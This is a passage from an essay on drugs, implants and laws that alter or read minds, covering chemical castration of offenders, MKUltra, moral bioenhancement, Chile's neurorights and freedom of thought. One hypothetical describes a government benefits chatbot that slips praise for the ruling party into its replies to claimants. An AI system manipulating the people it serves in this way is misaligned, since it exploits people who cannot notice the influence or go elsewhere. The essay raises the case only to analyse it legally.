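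The Guardian's government sources also said that ministers want more men to volunteer because it would ease overcrowding. Adult men's prisons are 98% full, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Toughest restrictions ever imposed on offenders on licence*. This could make a voluntary scheme less voluntary, because refusing the drug could reduce a man's chance of release even if nobody threatens him. Suppose a prison has to release 40 of 100 men to free up space, and each has the same chance. If 30 men take the drug and officials release all of them first, only ten places remain for the other 70, and their chance of release drops from 40% to 14%.

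The government could prevent this by forbidding parole boards from considering whether a man takes the medication. But if the drug makes him safer, the board would then be ignoring evidence that he could be released safely. A more effective drug would make this dilemma worse, because a man who refused it would look as if he wanted to keep the desire.

Some men want the drugs for their own benefit. A prisoner tormented by thoughts he hates may feel freer without them, and the ministry says there is growing evidence that the treatment reduces distress. It is less clear how the drugs benefit a man who doesn't mind his desires. A contributor to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog asks whether avoiding a future prison sentence should count as a benefit to him.

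The best argument for compulsory medication is that the most dangerous men may be the least likely to volunteer. Madsen reports critics' objections that forced medication is unethical and won't suit men who offend for power. Compulsion might also discourage honesty. A prisoner can now tell a psychiatrist about his fantasies and ask for help, but he would have a good reason to keep quiet if that conversation could lead to years of forced injections.

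Even willing patients can lose access to the treatment when they leave prison, which is when they could reoffend. Winder, Grubin and colleagues (2026) call for smoother transitions from prison to community care. They also found that clinicians outside prison were concerned about prescribing the drugs "off-label" (for a purpose that regulators haven't approved). Ensuring that willing patients can continue treatment after release would probably do more good than forcing the drugs on men who don't want them.

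### When a court can force someone to take a drug

The US Supreme Court set out a test for forced medication in *Sell v. United States* (2003). Prosecutors had charged Charles Sell, a dentist, with insurance fraud, but he had delusions and wasn't fit to stand trial. They wanted doctors to give him antipsychotic drugs against his will so that the trial could go ahead. The Court ruled that a judge can allow this only if four conditions hold. The test doesn't cover sexual offenders on parole, but applying it to them shows what a careful law would have to ask:

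| Condition | In a case like Sell's | For compulsory drugs to lower sex drive |
|---|---|---|
| An important public interest is at stake | The government wants to try someone for a serious crime | Preventing sexual assaults would surely qualify |
| The drug is likely to serve that interest | It will probably make him fit for trial, without side effects that spoil his defence | The state would need evidence that it works for this kind of offender |
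| Nothing less intrusive would work about as well | Other treatments would probably fail | Tagging, restricted movement and therapy might be enough |
| The drug is medically appropriate | It is in his best medical interest | It might be for a man with compulsive thoughts, but not for a healthy man |

The Court set aside the order to medicate Sell, partly because the lower courts hadn't properly considered whether side effects would make his trial unfair. It also told judges to check first whether a prisoner's dangerousness justified treatment. An earlier case, *Washington v. Harper* (1990), allows prisons to medicate a dangerous inmate with a serious mental illness if the treatment is in his medical interest.

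A better drug would make most of the *Sell* test easier to pass. If a pill reliably removed the urge to offend and had no side effects, a judge could easily find the second condition met, and tagging might no longer work "about as well" as the pill. The prisoner's main protection would be the fourth condition, but that depends on what doctors count as an illness, and American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

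### A sudden taste for Johnny Cash

Implants can also change desires, sometimes by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, with his consent, surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months his symptom score had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

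About then he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never been a great music lover and had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

The link with the batteries suggests that the current caused the change. But one case with no controls doesn't prove much, and Mantione and colleagues call for more research. They reject the idea that Mr. B. had developed a new obsession, because the music gave him pleasure and he didn't feel anxious without it. They also suggest that Cash's songs suited Mr. B.'s new confidence. In that case, the stimulator would have changed his taste by changing his mood.

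They could have tested the link by switching the stimulator on and off at random without telling him and letting him choose a record each time, though he might have noticed his anxiety returning when it was off. A positive result would show only that stimulation affected this man's taste. The surgeons weren't trying to make him a Cash fan and wouldn't know how to repeat the effect in another patient, so the case is far from the loyalty implants a dictator might want.

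### Should everyone be made more moral?

Some philosophers want to use biology to make people morally better, not just less dangerous. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human morality evolved in small groups, so people care about their families and neighbours but not much about strangers or the distant future. They also argue that technology lets ever smaller groups do enormous harm. They conclude that researchers should urgently look for biological ways to increase altruism and the sense of justice, alongside moral education.

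Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly engineered virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them is willing. If 10 million people have the skill, at least one is almost certainly willing. A treatment that removed the wish from 99% of such people would reduce that chance to about 10%, but only if they took it, and someone who wants to kill millions is unlikely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu therefore said in 2008 that there would be strong reasons to make safe moral enhancement obligatory, as education is.

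Parker Crutchfield goes further in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019). He argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it is a public health measure, and that doing it secretly would respect liberty, equality and autonomy better than doing it openly. For instance, if a government secretly put an enhancement drug in the water supply, police wouldn't have to force anyone to go to a clinic. But people who didn't know about the drug couldn't report its side effects, check who controlled the dose or vote to stop it. Crutchfield argues only that enhancement should be secret if it should be compulsory, so readers who find secret dosing intolerable can take his argument as a reason to reject compulsion too.

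John Harris objects that moral enhancement threatens freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people must be free to fall, because there is no virtue in doing what you couldn't help doing. He would rather improve people's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu reply that a kind person who would never torture anyone isn't less free than a cruel one who might. That seems right about someone who grew up kind, but it doesn't settle whether a government may make a cruel person kind without asking him. Harris's objection is much weaker when a man asks for a drug to help him resist an urge he hates.

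Robert Sparrow is more worried about who would be in charge. In two papers from 2014, he points out that a programme for everyone would require the state to choose one controversial view of what makes a person good. A teacher tries to do something similar, but her pupils can argue with her, as they could not with a drug, and sometimes she learns that she was wrong. He also fears that people who said they were biologically more moral would claim a right to rule, even if the science behind this was bogus.

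It would be hard to choose which changes a drug should make, because people disagree about what counts as moral improvement. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of an SSRI made volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, in cases where the harm was vivid. Someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong would call that moral improvement, while someone who thinks saving the most lives matters most would call it the opposite, and better drugs wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

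Persson and Savulescu's argument is strongest for desires that almost everyone condemns, such as the wish to kill millions. It gets weaker as the list of bad desires grows, and a government that could alter desires at will would be under constant pressure to add to that list.

### The CIA's search for mind control

In 1953, amid fears that communist countries had learned to brainwash prisoners, the CIA began a secret programme called MKUltra to look for drugs that would make people tell the truth, forget what they had done or follow orders. The chemist Sidney Gottlieb ran the programme, which eventually included 149 projects at universities, hospitals and prisons, many of them funded through front organisations.

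At a federal hospital for addicted prisoners in Kentucky, researchers gave one group of men LSD for 77 days in a row and rewarded volunteers with the drugs they were addicted to. In San Francisco, prostitutes working for the CIA brought men to a flat, where agents secretly drugged the men and watched them through a one-way mirror. In Montreal, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to erase patients' habits with intensive electric shocks and long drugged sleep, then played them recorded messages thousands of times to instil new ones. Many patients lost memories, but there is no good evidence that he could choose what they wanted or believed afterwards. Frank Olson, an Army scientist, died in a fall from a hotel window nine days after Gottlieb's team secretly gave him LSD.

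In 1972 Gottlieb concluded that the drugs affected people too unpredictably to be useful in operations. The next year the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the files destroyed, so nobody can rule out a hidden success. But nothing in the surviving records suggests one, and the CIA would have had much less need for the polygraph if it had a reliable truth drug.

After Congress and journalists exposed the experiments, President Ford signed an order in 1976 that banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their informed, written consent, witnessed by an outsider. Later presidents extended the rule to other experiments on people. American judges in Nuremberg had already declared voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors, but the CIA ignored this principle in MKUltra.

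Consent rules therefore work only if someone outside the programme can find out about it and punish violations. Even then, victims may not get compensation. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled that a former soldier couldn't sue for damages over the LSD the Army had secretly given him in 1958.

### Drugs in the air

Drugging a crowd through the air makes individual consent impossible. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of powerful sedatives related to fentanyl into the building and then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the chemicals.

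The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons but makes an exception for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Some governments argued that the exception covered sedatives. In December 2021 the treaty's members decided by vote, over Russia's opposition, that using aerosolised chemicals that act on the central nervous system isn't consistent with law enforcement. The decision doesn't cover injections or pills.

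The main argument for this decision was safety. When a drug is sprayed into a theatre, a child near the vent breathes in far more than a large man at the back, so a release that puts the man to sleep can kill the child. But the decision's wording doesn't mention safety, so it would also apply to a harmless spray that made protesters lose interest in protesting.

### Who gets these treatments first

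Governments tend to force such tools on unpopular people first because doing so meets little opposition. Few voters will defend a child abuser's right to his sex drive, and he can do little to defend it himself from prison. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of homosexual acts, and he accepted a year of oestrogen treatment instead of prison. Twenty years later, Charles Moan and Robert Heath in New Orleans reported using implanted electrodes to try to make a gay man attracted to women. Secret programmes also avoid opposition, because their subjects can't object to something they don't know about.

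Voluntary medicine doesn't fit this pattern, and it has often come first. Doctors prescribed SSRIs to large numbers of depressed people before prisons adopted them, and psychiatrists were studying LSD before MKUltra began. Surgeons developed modern deep brain stimulation to treat tremor and Parkinson's disease. The most widely used desire-changing drugs may now be weight-loss injections such as semaglutide, which reduce appetite and often preoccupation with food. KFF, a health research organisation, reported that about one in eight American adults had taken such a drug by 2024, and most presumably wanted to eat less.

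Governments are most likely to try these tools without free consent on unpopular groups and in secret programmes, but the tools may originate elsewhere. This makes it hard to stop coercion by restricting research or sale, because a drug that a court forces on a prisoner may already be helping thousands of willing patients. A ban on MKUltra wouldn't have affected Sandoz, the company that first made LSD and supplied it to psychiatrists.

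Voluntary use also makes a drug safer and more familiar, which makes it easier to argue for compulsion. If millions of people were happily taking a pill that curbed their temper, a judge might see little harm in ordering it for a man convicted of assault, or a school in suggesting it for a difficult pupil. A law could allow a use only if the person can refuse without losing anything they would otherwise have had, such as their place in the queue for parole. The weight-loss patient can refuse without such a loss, but California's parolees can't, and a British prisoner's position depends on how the parole board treats his refusal.

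## Rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought

The laws on drugs that lower sex drive cover only one kind of treatment and offender. Some lawmakers and philosophers would rather give everyone a right over their own mind, which judges could apply to drugs, headsets and technologies not yet invented. Chile added a similar right to its constitution in 2021, and two years later its Supreme Court ruled against an American company that stored a customer's brain recordings. International law has included a right to freedom of thought for decades, but courts have hardly ever applied it.

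### How brain activity got into Chile's constitution

The amendment grew out of work that Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator, began in 2019 with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University. Yuste campaigns for "neurorights", meaning special legal protection for the brain and mind. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), the official legislative history, dates the proposal by Girardi and four other senators to 7 October 2020. They took five rights from Yuste:

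- mental privacy
- personal identity and autonomy
- free will and self-determination
- fair access to technology that improves the mind
- protection from biased algorithms

None of the five survived as a separate right. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) explains that lawmakers had trouble defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts". The final text is one paragraph in the official gazette (Diario Oficial, 2021). It requires science and technology to serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. It also requires parliament to regulate how others use technology on people, and especially to protect brain activity "as well as the information coming from it".

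The Senate approved the final text by 39 votes to none, and the lower house backed the proposal by 143 to none with one abstention. Belisario and his co-authors, critics of neurorights, worry that nobody seriously debated the amendment. It was also easy to support because it left the difficult details to a later law.

Chile was still working on that law in April 2026. The bill had passed the Senate, and a lower-house committee was hearing experts, including Yuste, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. Critics say the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that its consent rules could block deep brain stimulation for patients who can't consent. A paralysed woman who can't speak might also be unable to consent to a device that would let her communicate.

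### Girardi's headset

Girardi also brought the first case. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a headband made by the San Francisco company Emotiv to record the brain's electrical activity. He accepted the company's terms and used the free licence, which didn't let him export his recordings, and Emotiv kept them in its cloud. He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete them and rewrite its privacy policy, and to stop it selling the headband in Chile until it had done so.

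Emotiv replied that he had consented, that the dangers he listed (such as hacking and resale) were hypothetical, and that he had never asked it to delete anything. It also said that the data it kept for research was anonymous and so no longer counted as personal data under Chilean law.

An appeals court rejected his claim, but the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that decision in August. The Supreme Court's most useful reasoning concerns consent. Chilean law requires that participants in scientific research consent to it specifically, knowing its purpose. The judges held that customers don't give this consent by accepting a device's terms, and that a company can't avoid the requirement by anonymizing the data.

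The court found that Emotiv had violated the constitutional guarantees of mental and physical integrity and of privacy by selling the headset without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had evaluated it. It ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it had stored from Girardi's use of the device, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. It didn't order a new privacy policy or a halt to sales. Emotiv told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that it would delete the data and had stopped selling in Chile until it could show that it complied with the law.

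The health authority had already told the courts that the headset needed no authorisation. In 2024, after the examination, it concluded that Insight wasn't a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use rather than diagnosis or treatment. The judges had wanted new brain devices checked before they went on sale, but the health authority had in effect said that this wasn't its responsibility.

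Lawyers disagree about whether the amendment made any difference. Belisario and colleagues argue that the court should have decided the case under ordinary data protection law, which already lets people have their data deleted. They add that Girardi was not a vulnerable consumer, since he knew the risks and was promoting his own reform. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) argue that data protection law is inadequate for brain recordings and that neurorights are needed. Belisario and colleagues seem right about the deletion, which Emotiv said any user could request. The amendment mattered more to the court's demand for an official review before sale, but that part of the ruling achieved the least.

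### Why freedom of thought has no exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that took effect in 1976, protects "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Lawyers divide this freedom into an outer part, which covers how people act on their beliefs, and an inner part, which covers the beliefs themselves. A state may limit the outer part by law when necessary to protect interests such as public safety or other people's rights, so it can stop a preacher from blocking a hospital entrance. It may never interfere with what he believes, even during a national emergency.

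One reason to make the inner part of the right absolute is that a thought harms nobody unless someone acts on it, so a government has nothing to weigh against the right. Another is that people need freedom of thought to use their other rights. People gain little from being allowed to vote or publish if their government has chosen their opinions. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights".

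A near-perfect lie detector would make the first reason harder to defend. If a test showed that a laboratory technician intended to release a deadly virus, most people would want the police to act. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021) includes intentions that have not been acted on among the thoughts a state must never punish. The police might justify taking away the technician's laboratory pass as prevention, but if they had forced him to take the test, they would already have broken the rule against making people reveal their thoughts.

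Ahmed Shaheed's report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief was the first attempt within the UN to set out the full content of the right to freedom of thought. More than 100 national constitutions recognise the right, yet he found almost no rulings on it. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the Covenant, had possibly considered it in one case and otherwise decided on other grounds. This may be because a government can't justify interfering with someone's thoughts once a judge finds that it has done so, which gives a cautious judge reason to look for a weaker right that can be balanced against other interests.

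### Revealing and altering thoughts

The Human Rights Committee wrote in 1993 that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts". Taken literally, this would make trials hard to run, because courts order witnesses to say what they remember and believe. A government could argue that a compulsory lie detector test only enforces the witness's existing duty to tell the truth. The witness could answer that the law had always left her the practical ability to keep something to herself. Shaheed's report doesn't settle how far the rule goes, though he thinks the rule arguably includes a right to stay silent without explaining why.

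The rule against punishing thoughts applies whether or not the state has identified them correctly. If a ministry dismisses two clerks because a machine classified them as disloyal, and the machine was right about only one, both can object that they were punished for what the ministry believed they thought. Making the machine more accurate would not weaken that objection.

On altering thoughts, Shaheed describes three methods that scholars think could violate the right:

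- Coercion uses force or threats. The Human Rights Committee has counted restricting someone's access to jobs, schooling or medical care as coercion in cases about religion. Ordinary persuasion doesn't count.
- Modification changes the brain's chemistry or function directly, without free and informed consent. Ewen Cameron's electric shocks in Montreal would be an example.
- Manipulation works through a person's psychology but takes control of it. Shaheed suggests looking at whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, how unequal the two sides were, and whether it did harm.

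Suppose a government chatbot that handles unemployment benefits adds praise for the ruling party to its replies whenever someone asks about a late payment. The claimants haven't agreed to this, may not notice it, and can't take their claim elsewhere. The praise may not harm them in any way they could prove. Some of the scholars Shaheed cites think harm makes manipulation worse but isn't required for it to violate freedom of thought. That right might therefore cover this chatbot even if the EU's ban on manipulative AI, which requires significant harm, did not.

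It is less clear whether the right covers people's preferences. International law doesn't define "thought". The law professor Nita Farahany told Shaheed that it means mental content that is "rich" or "substantive", as distinct from emotions, inclinations and preferences. On that definition, a government could argue that a pill that made people stop caring about politics did not affect their thoughts. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking. But if the right covers every desire and mood, a court could never order antipsychotic drugs for a dangerous patient who refused them, because an absolute right allows no exceptions. The right would be hard to keep absolute if "thought" were defined broadly, but a narrow definition would leave out many technologies that change preferences.

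### The newer rules

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It urges governments to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse by companies and employers, and warns of products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It covers products from design to disposal. But it isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes.

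American states have gone further by passing laws to protect neural data, starting with Colorado in April 2024. The idea came from Sean Pauzauskie, a doctor who approached his local representative, Cathy Kipp, at a constituent meeting (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Such laws have met little opposition. *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that California's bill passed by votes of 38–0 and 76–0. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* adds Vermont, in 2026, and a Delaware bill that was then waiting for the governor's signature. About 15% of Americans live in the five states that had passed laws by then.

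These laws mostly add neural data to the sensitive information that existing privacy laws protect. Colorado and Montana require a company to get express consent first. In California, people can tell a company to limit how it uses the data.

In September 2025 three Democratic senators introduced the federal MIND Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would study what protection neural data needs, and the White House's science office would issue guidance on how federal agencies use neurotechnology, as Inside Privacy explains. The bill wouldn't give anyone new rights over their data. In May 2026 it was still in committee with no vote scheduled, according to *MIND Act of 2025* on the campaign site Modern Action.

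| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 | Thought on any subject | States that have ratified the Covenant | National courts in some countries; the Human Rights Committee hears complaints if the state allows them | In force, rarely applied |
| Chile's amendment | Brain activity and information from it | Parliament, and in practice companies too | Chilean courts | In force; the detailed law was still a bill in April |
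| UNESCO recommendation | Neurotechnology from design to disposal | Nobody | Nobody | Adopted in 2025 |
| State neural-data laws | Neural data, which each state defines differently | Mainly companies | Mostly state attorneys general; also a privacy agency in California | Four in force; Vermont's passed in 2026 |
| MIND Act | Neural data and other data that reveals mental states | The FTC and the White House science office at first; federal agencies later | Not yet relevant | A bill, last reported in committee |

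Unlike Girardi, users in the four states whose laws are in force generally can't sue over misuse of their neural data. They depend on an attorney general to take up their complaints. Some bills introduced in 2026, including two in Illinois, would let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

Consent rules do little to protect job applicants who feel they have to volunteer because others have. A California bill would instead restrict the use of workplace surveillance tools, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States*.

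### Whether the mind needs new rights

Another list, proposed in 2017 by the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno, contains four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last would protect people from unwanted changes to their personality. Mr. B., who came to love Johnny Cash after brain surgery, welcomed the change and so would have had no complaint under this right, but a patient who felt like a stranger to himself might have one.

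Farahany prefers a single idea, cognitive liberty, meaning people's right to make their own decisions about their brains and mental experiences. She would protect it mainly by updating three existing rights: privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. She treats freedom of thought as absolute but would let governments limit mental privacy for strong enough reasons.

The main argument for new rights is that the existing ones are too vague to protect the mind. A judge who has never seen a ruling on freedom of thought may be reluctant to write the first one, and a legal text that names brain activity makes it easier to do so. With such a text, companies also know in advance that brain recordings need special care.

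Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who has long wanted courts to take freedom of thought seriously, thinks Yuste's proposals are a mistake. He argues that existing rights already cover the real dangers, and that lawyers should work out what those rights require. He also worries about rights inflation, in which each new human right makes the others count for less. Another problem is that Yuste's proposed right to free will would require judges to decide when someone had violated it, though philosophers don't agree on whether free will exists.

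New rights could also weaken old ones more directly. Suppose a country adopts a right to mental privacy "subject to the needs of public security", and police then force a student to take a brain test. Her lawyer cites freedom of thought, which has no exceptions. The government can answer that parliament wrote a specific rule for brain tests, with an exception, and that the judge should apply that rule instead. If the new right mentions only the brain, a judge might also conclude that other ways of reading minds are allowed. Belisario and his co-authors make a related point with the analogy that the invention of new weapons doesn't change the right to life.

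The record so far mostly supports Bublitz on government coercion. In *Selvi*, India's Supreme Court banned compulsory brain tests using the rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination, without any neurorights. The record supports him less on companies, because existing rights don't specify who should inspect a headset or what its maker must tell customers. Chile's amendment didn't specify this either. An ordinary law could, and it would be much easier to update than a constitution as the technology changes.

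### A camera that infers lies

Suppose a letting agent interviews tenants by video. Software scores how honest they are about their income by measuring their pupils and reading their pulse from tiny changes in the colour of their faces, without touching them or recording their brain waves.

Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* compares the definitions in the first four state laws. Applied to this camera, they have similar results for different reasons:

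| State | How it limits neural data | Would the camera's readings count? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information | Almost certainly not |
| Montana | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate | No |
| Connecticut | Includes only measurements of the central nervous system | No |
| Colorado | Includes the peripheral nervous system, but only if the data is for identifying someone | Probably not |

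So these laws cover a headset that helps its owner relax but not a camera used to judge whether she is lying. Other rules might help. California's general privacy law, for example, covers inferences about people, so a tenant could usually ask a large company for her score, though she might not know that it exists.

Chile's wording is broader, and a lawyer could argue that a racing pulse is information coming from brain activity, since the brain speeds up the heart. But everything people do comes from brain activity, including typing and walking. According to Stanford Law School, Chilean law doesn't clearly settle how to treat even the scores a headset's own software calculates from brain waves, and the camera is a harder case.

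Article 18 suits this problem better because it doesn't depend on the device. Shaheed discusses governments that infer "extremist" thoughts from messages and internet searches, without any sensor. But the Covenant binds states, so the tenant would have to argue that her government had failed to protect her from the letting agent. The MIND Act's study would also include data that reveals mental states without measuring the brain, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025), but the study wouldn't restrict the camera's use.

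Widening the definition of neural data would cause other problems, because a law that covered every measurement affected by the nervous system would treat a bathroom scale with a pulse sensor like a brain implant. A law could instead restrict particular uses, for example by barring rental agents from using software to judge whether applicants believe what they say. That rule would cover headsets, cameras and later technologies, but it would cover a fitness watch only if an agent used its readings to judge an applicant's honesty.

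### An agency that claims an exemption

Suppose a bomb goes off in a capital city. The intelligence agency detains 500 students and wants to force them to take an accurate brain test that would show which sympathise with the bombers. The agency says national security overrides the students' rights.

Under Article 18 that argument fails, because the inner part of the right has no security exception. The agency's lawyers could instead argue that the test measures "risk" or "recognition" rather than thoughts, and that it affects only privacy, which the Covenant protects only from arbitrary or unlawful interference. The outcome would then depend on what counts as thought, which the law has never defined.

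Even if the students were right, they might have no way to enforce the rule. They could complain to the Human Rights Committee only if their country had accepted its complaints procedure, and normally only after trying their own courts. The United States hasn't accepted it. It also ratified the Covenant with a declaration meant to stop people from relying on these rights directly in American courts. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

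The newer rules would restrain the agency less. Chilean students could go to court as Girardi did, but the amendment lets parliament set the conditions for using technology on people, so parliament could try to authorise the tests. The American state laws regulate companies and generally let them hand over data in response to a valid legal order, so an agency that couldn't test a student might instead get recordings from the maker of her headset. A brochure on the UNESCO recommendation lists surveillance, coercion and use in security settings as risks (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026), but the recommendation is not legally binding.

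The MIND Act comes closest to dealing with security agencies in advance. According to Modern Action, it would eventually require federal agencies to follow new rules before buying or using neurotechnology that handles neural data. Congress would have to make sure those rules didn't exempt the agencies most likely to want the technology.

The case for an exemption is strongest when a second bomb may be about to go off. An accurate test limited to the question "Do you know where the next bomb is?" could save lives. A government could let a judge approve that question for people already under strong suspicion. But the rule would then no longer be absolute, and once a test began, only the examiner's restraint would keep the agency from asking suspects about their politics. An outside inspector who could see the recordings would provide some protection, which MKUltra's subjects never had.

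The agency could also avoid the word "compulsory" by inviting the students to clear their names. If the university expelled those who refused, they could point out that the Human Rights Committee has treated the loss of schooling as coercion. If the agency instead secretly put them on a watch list, they would have nothing to take to court.
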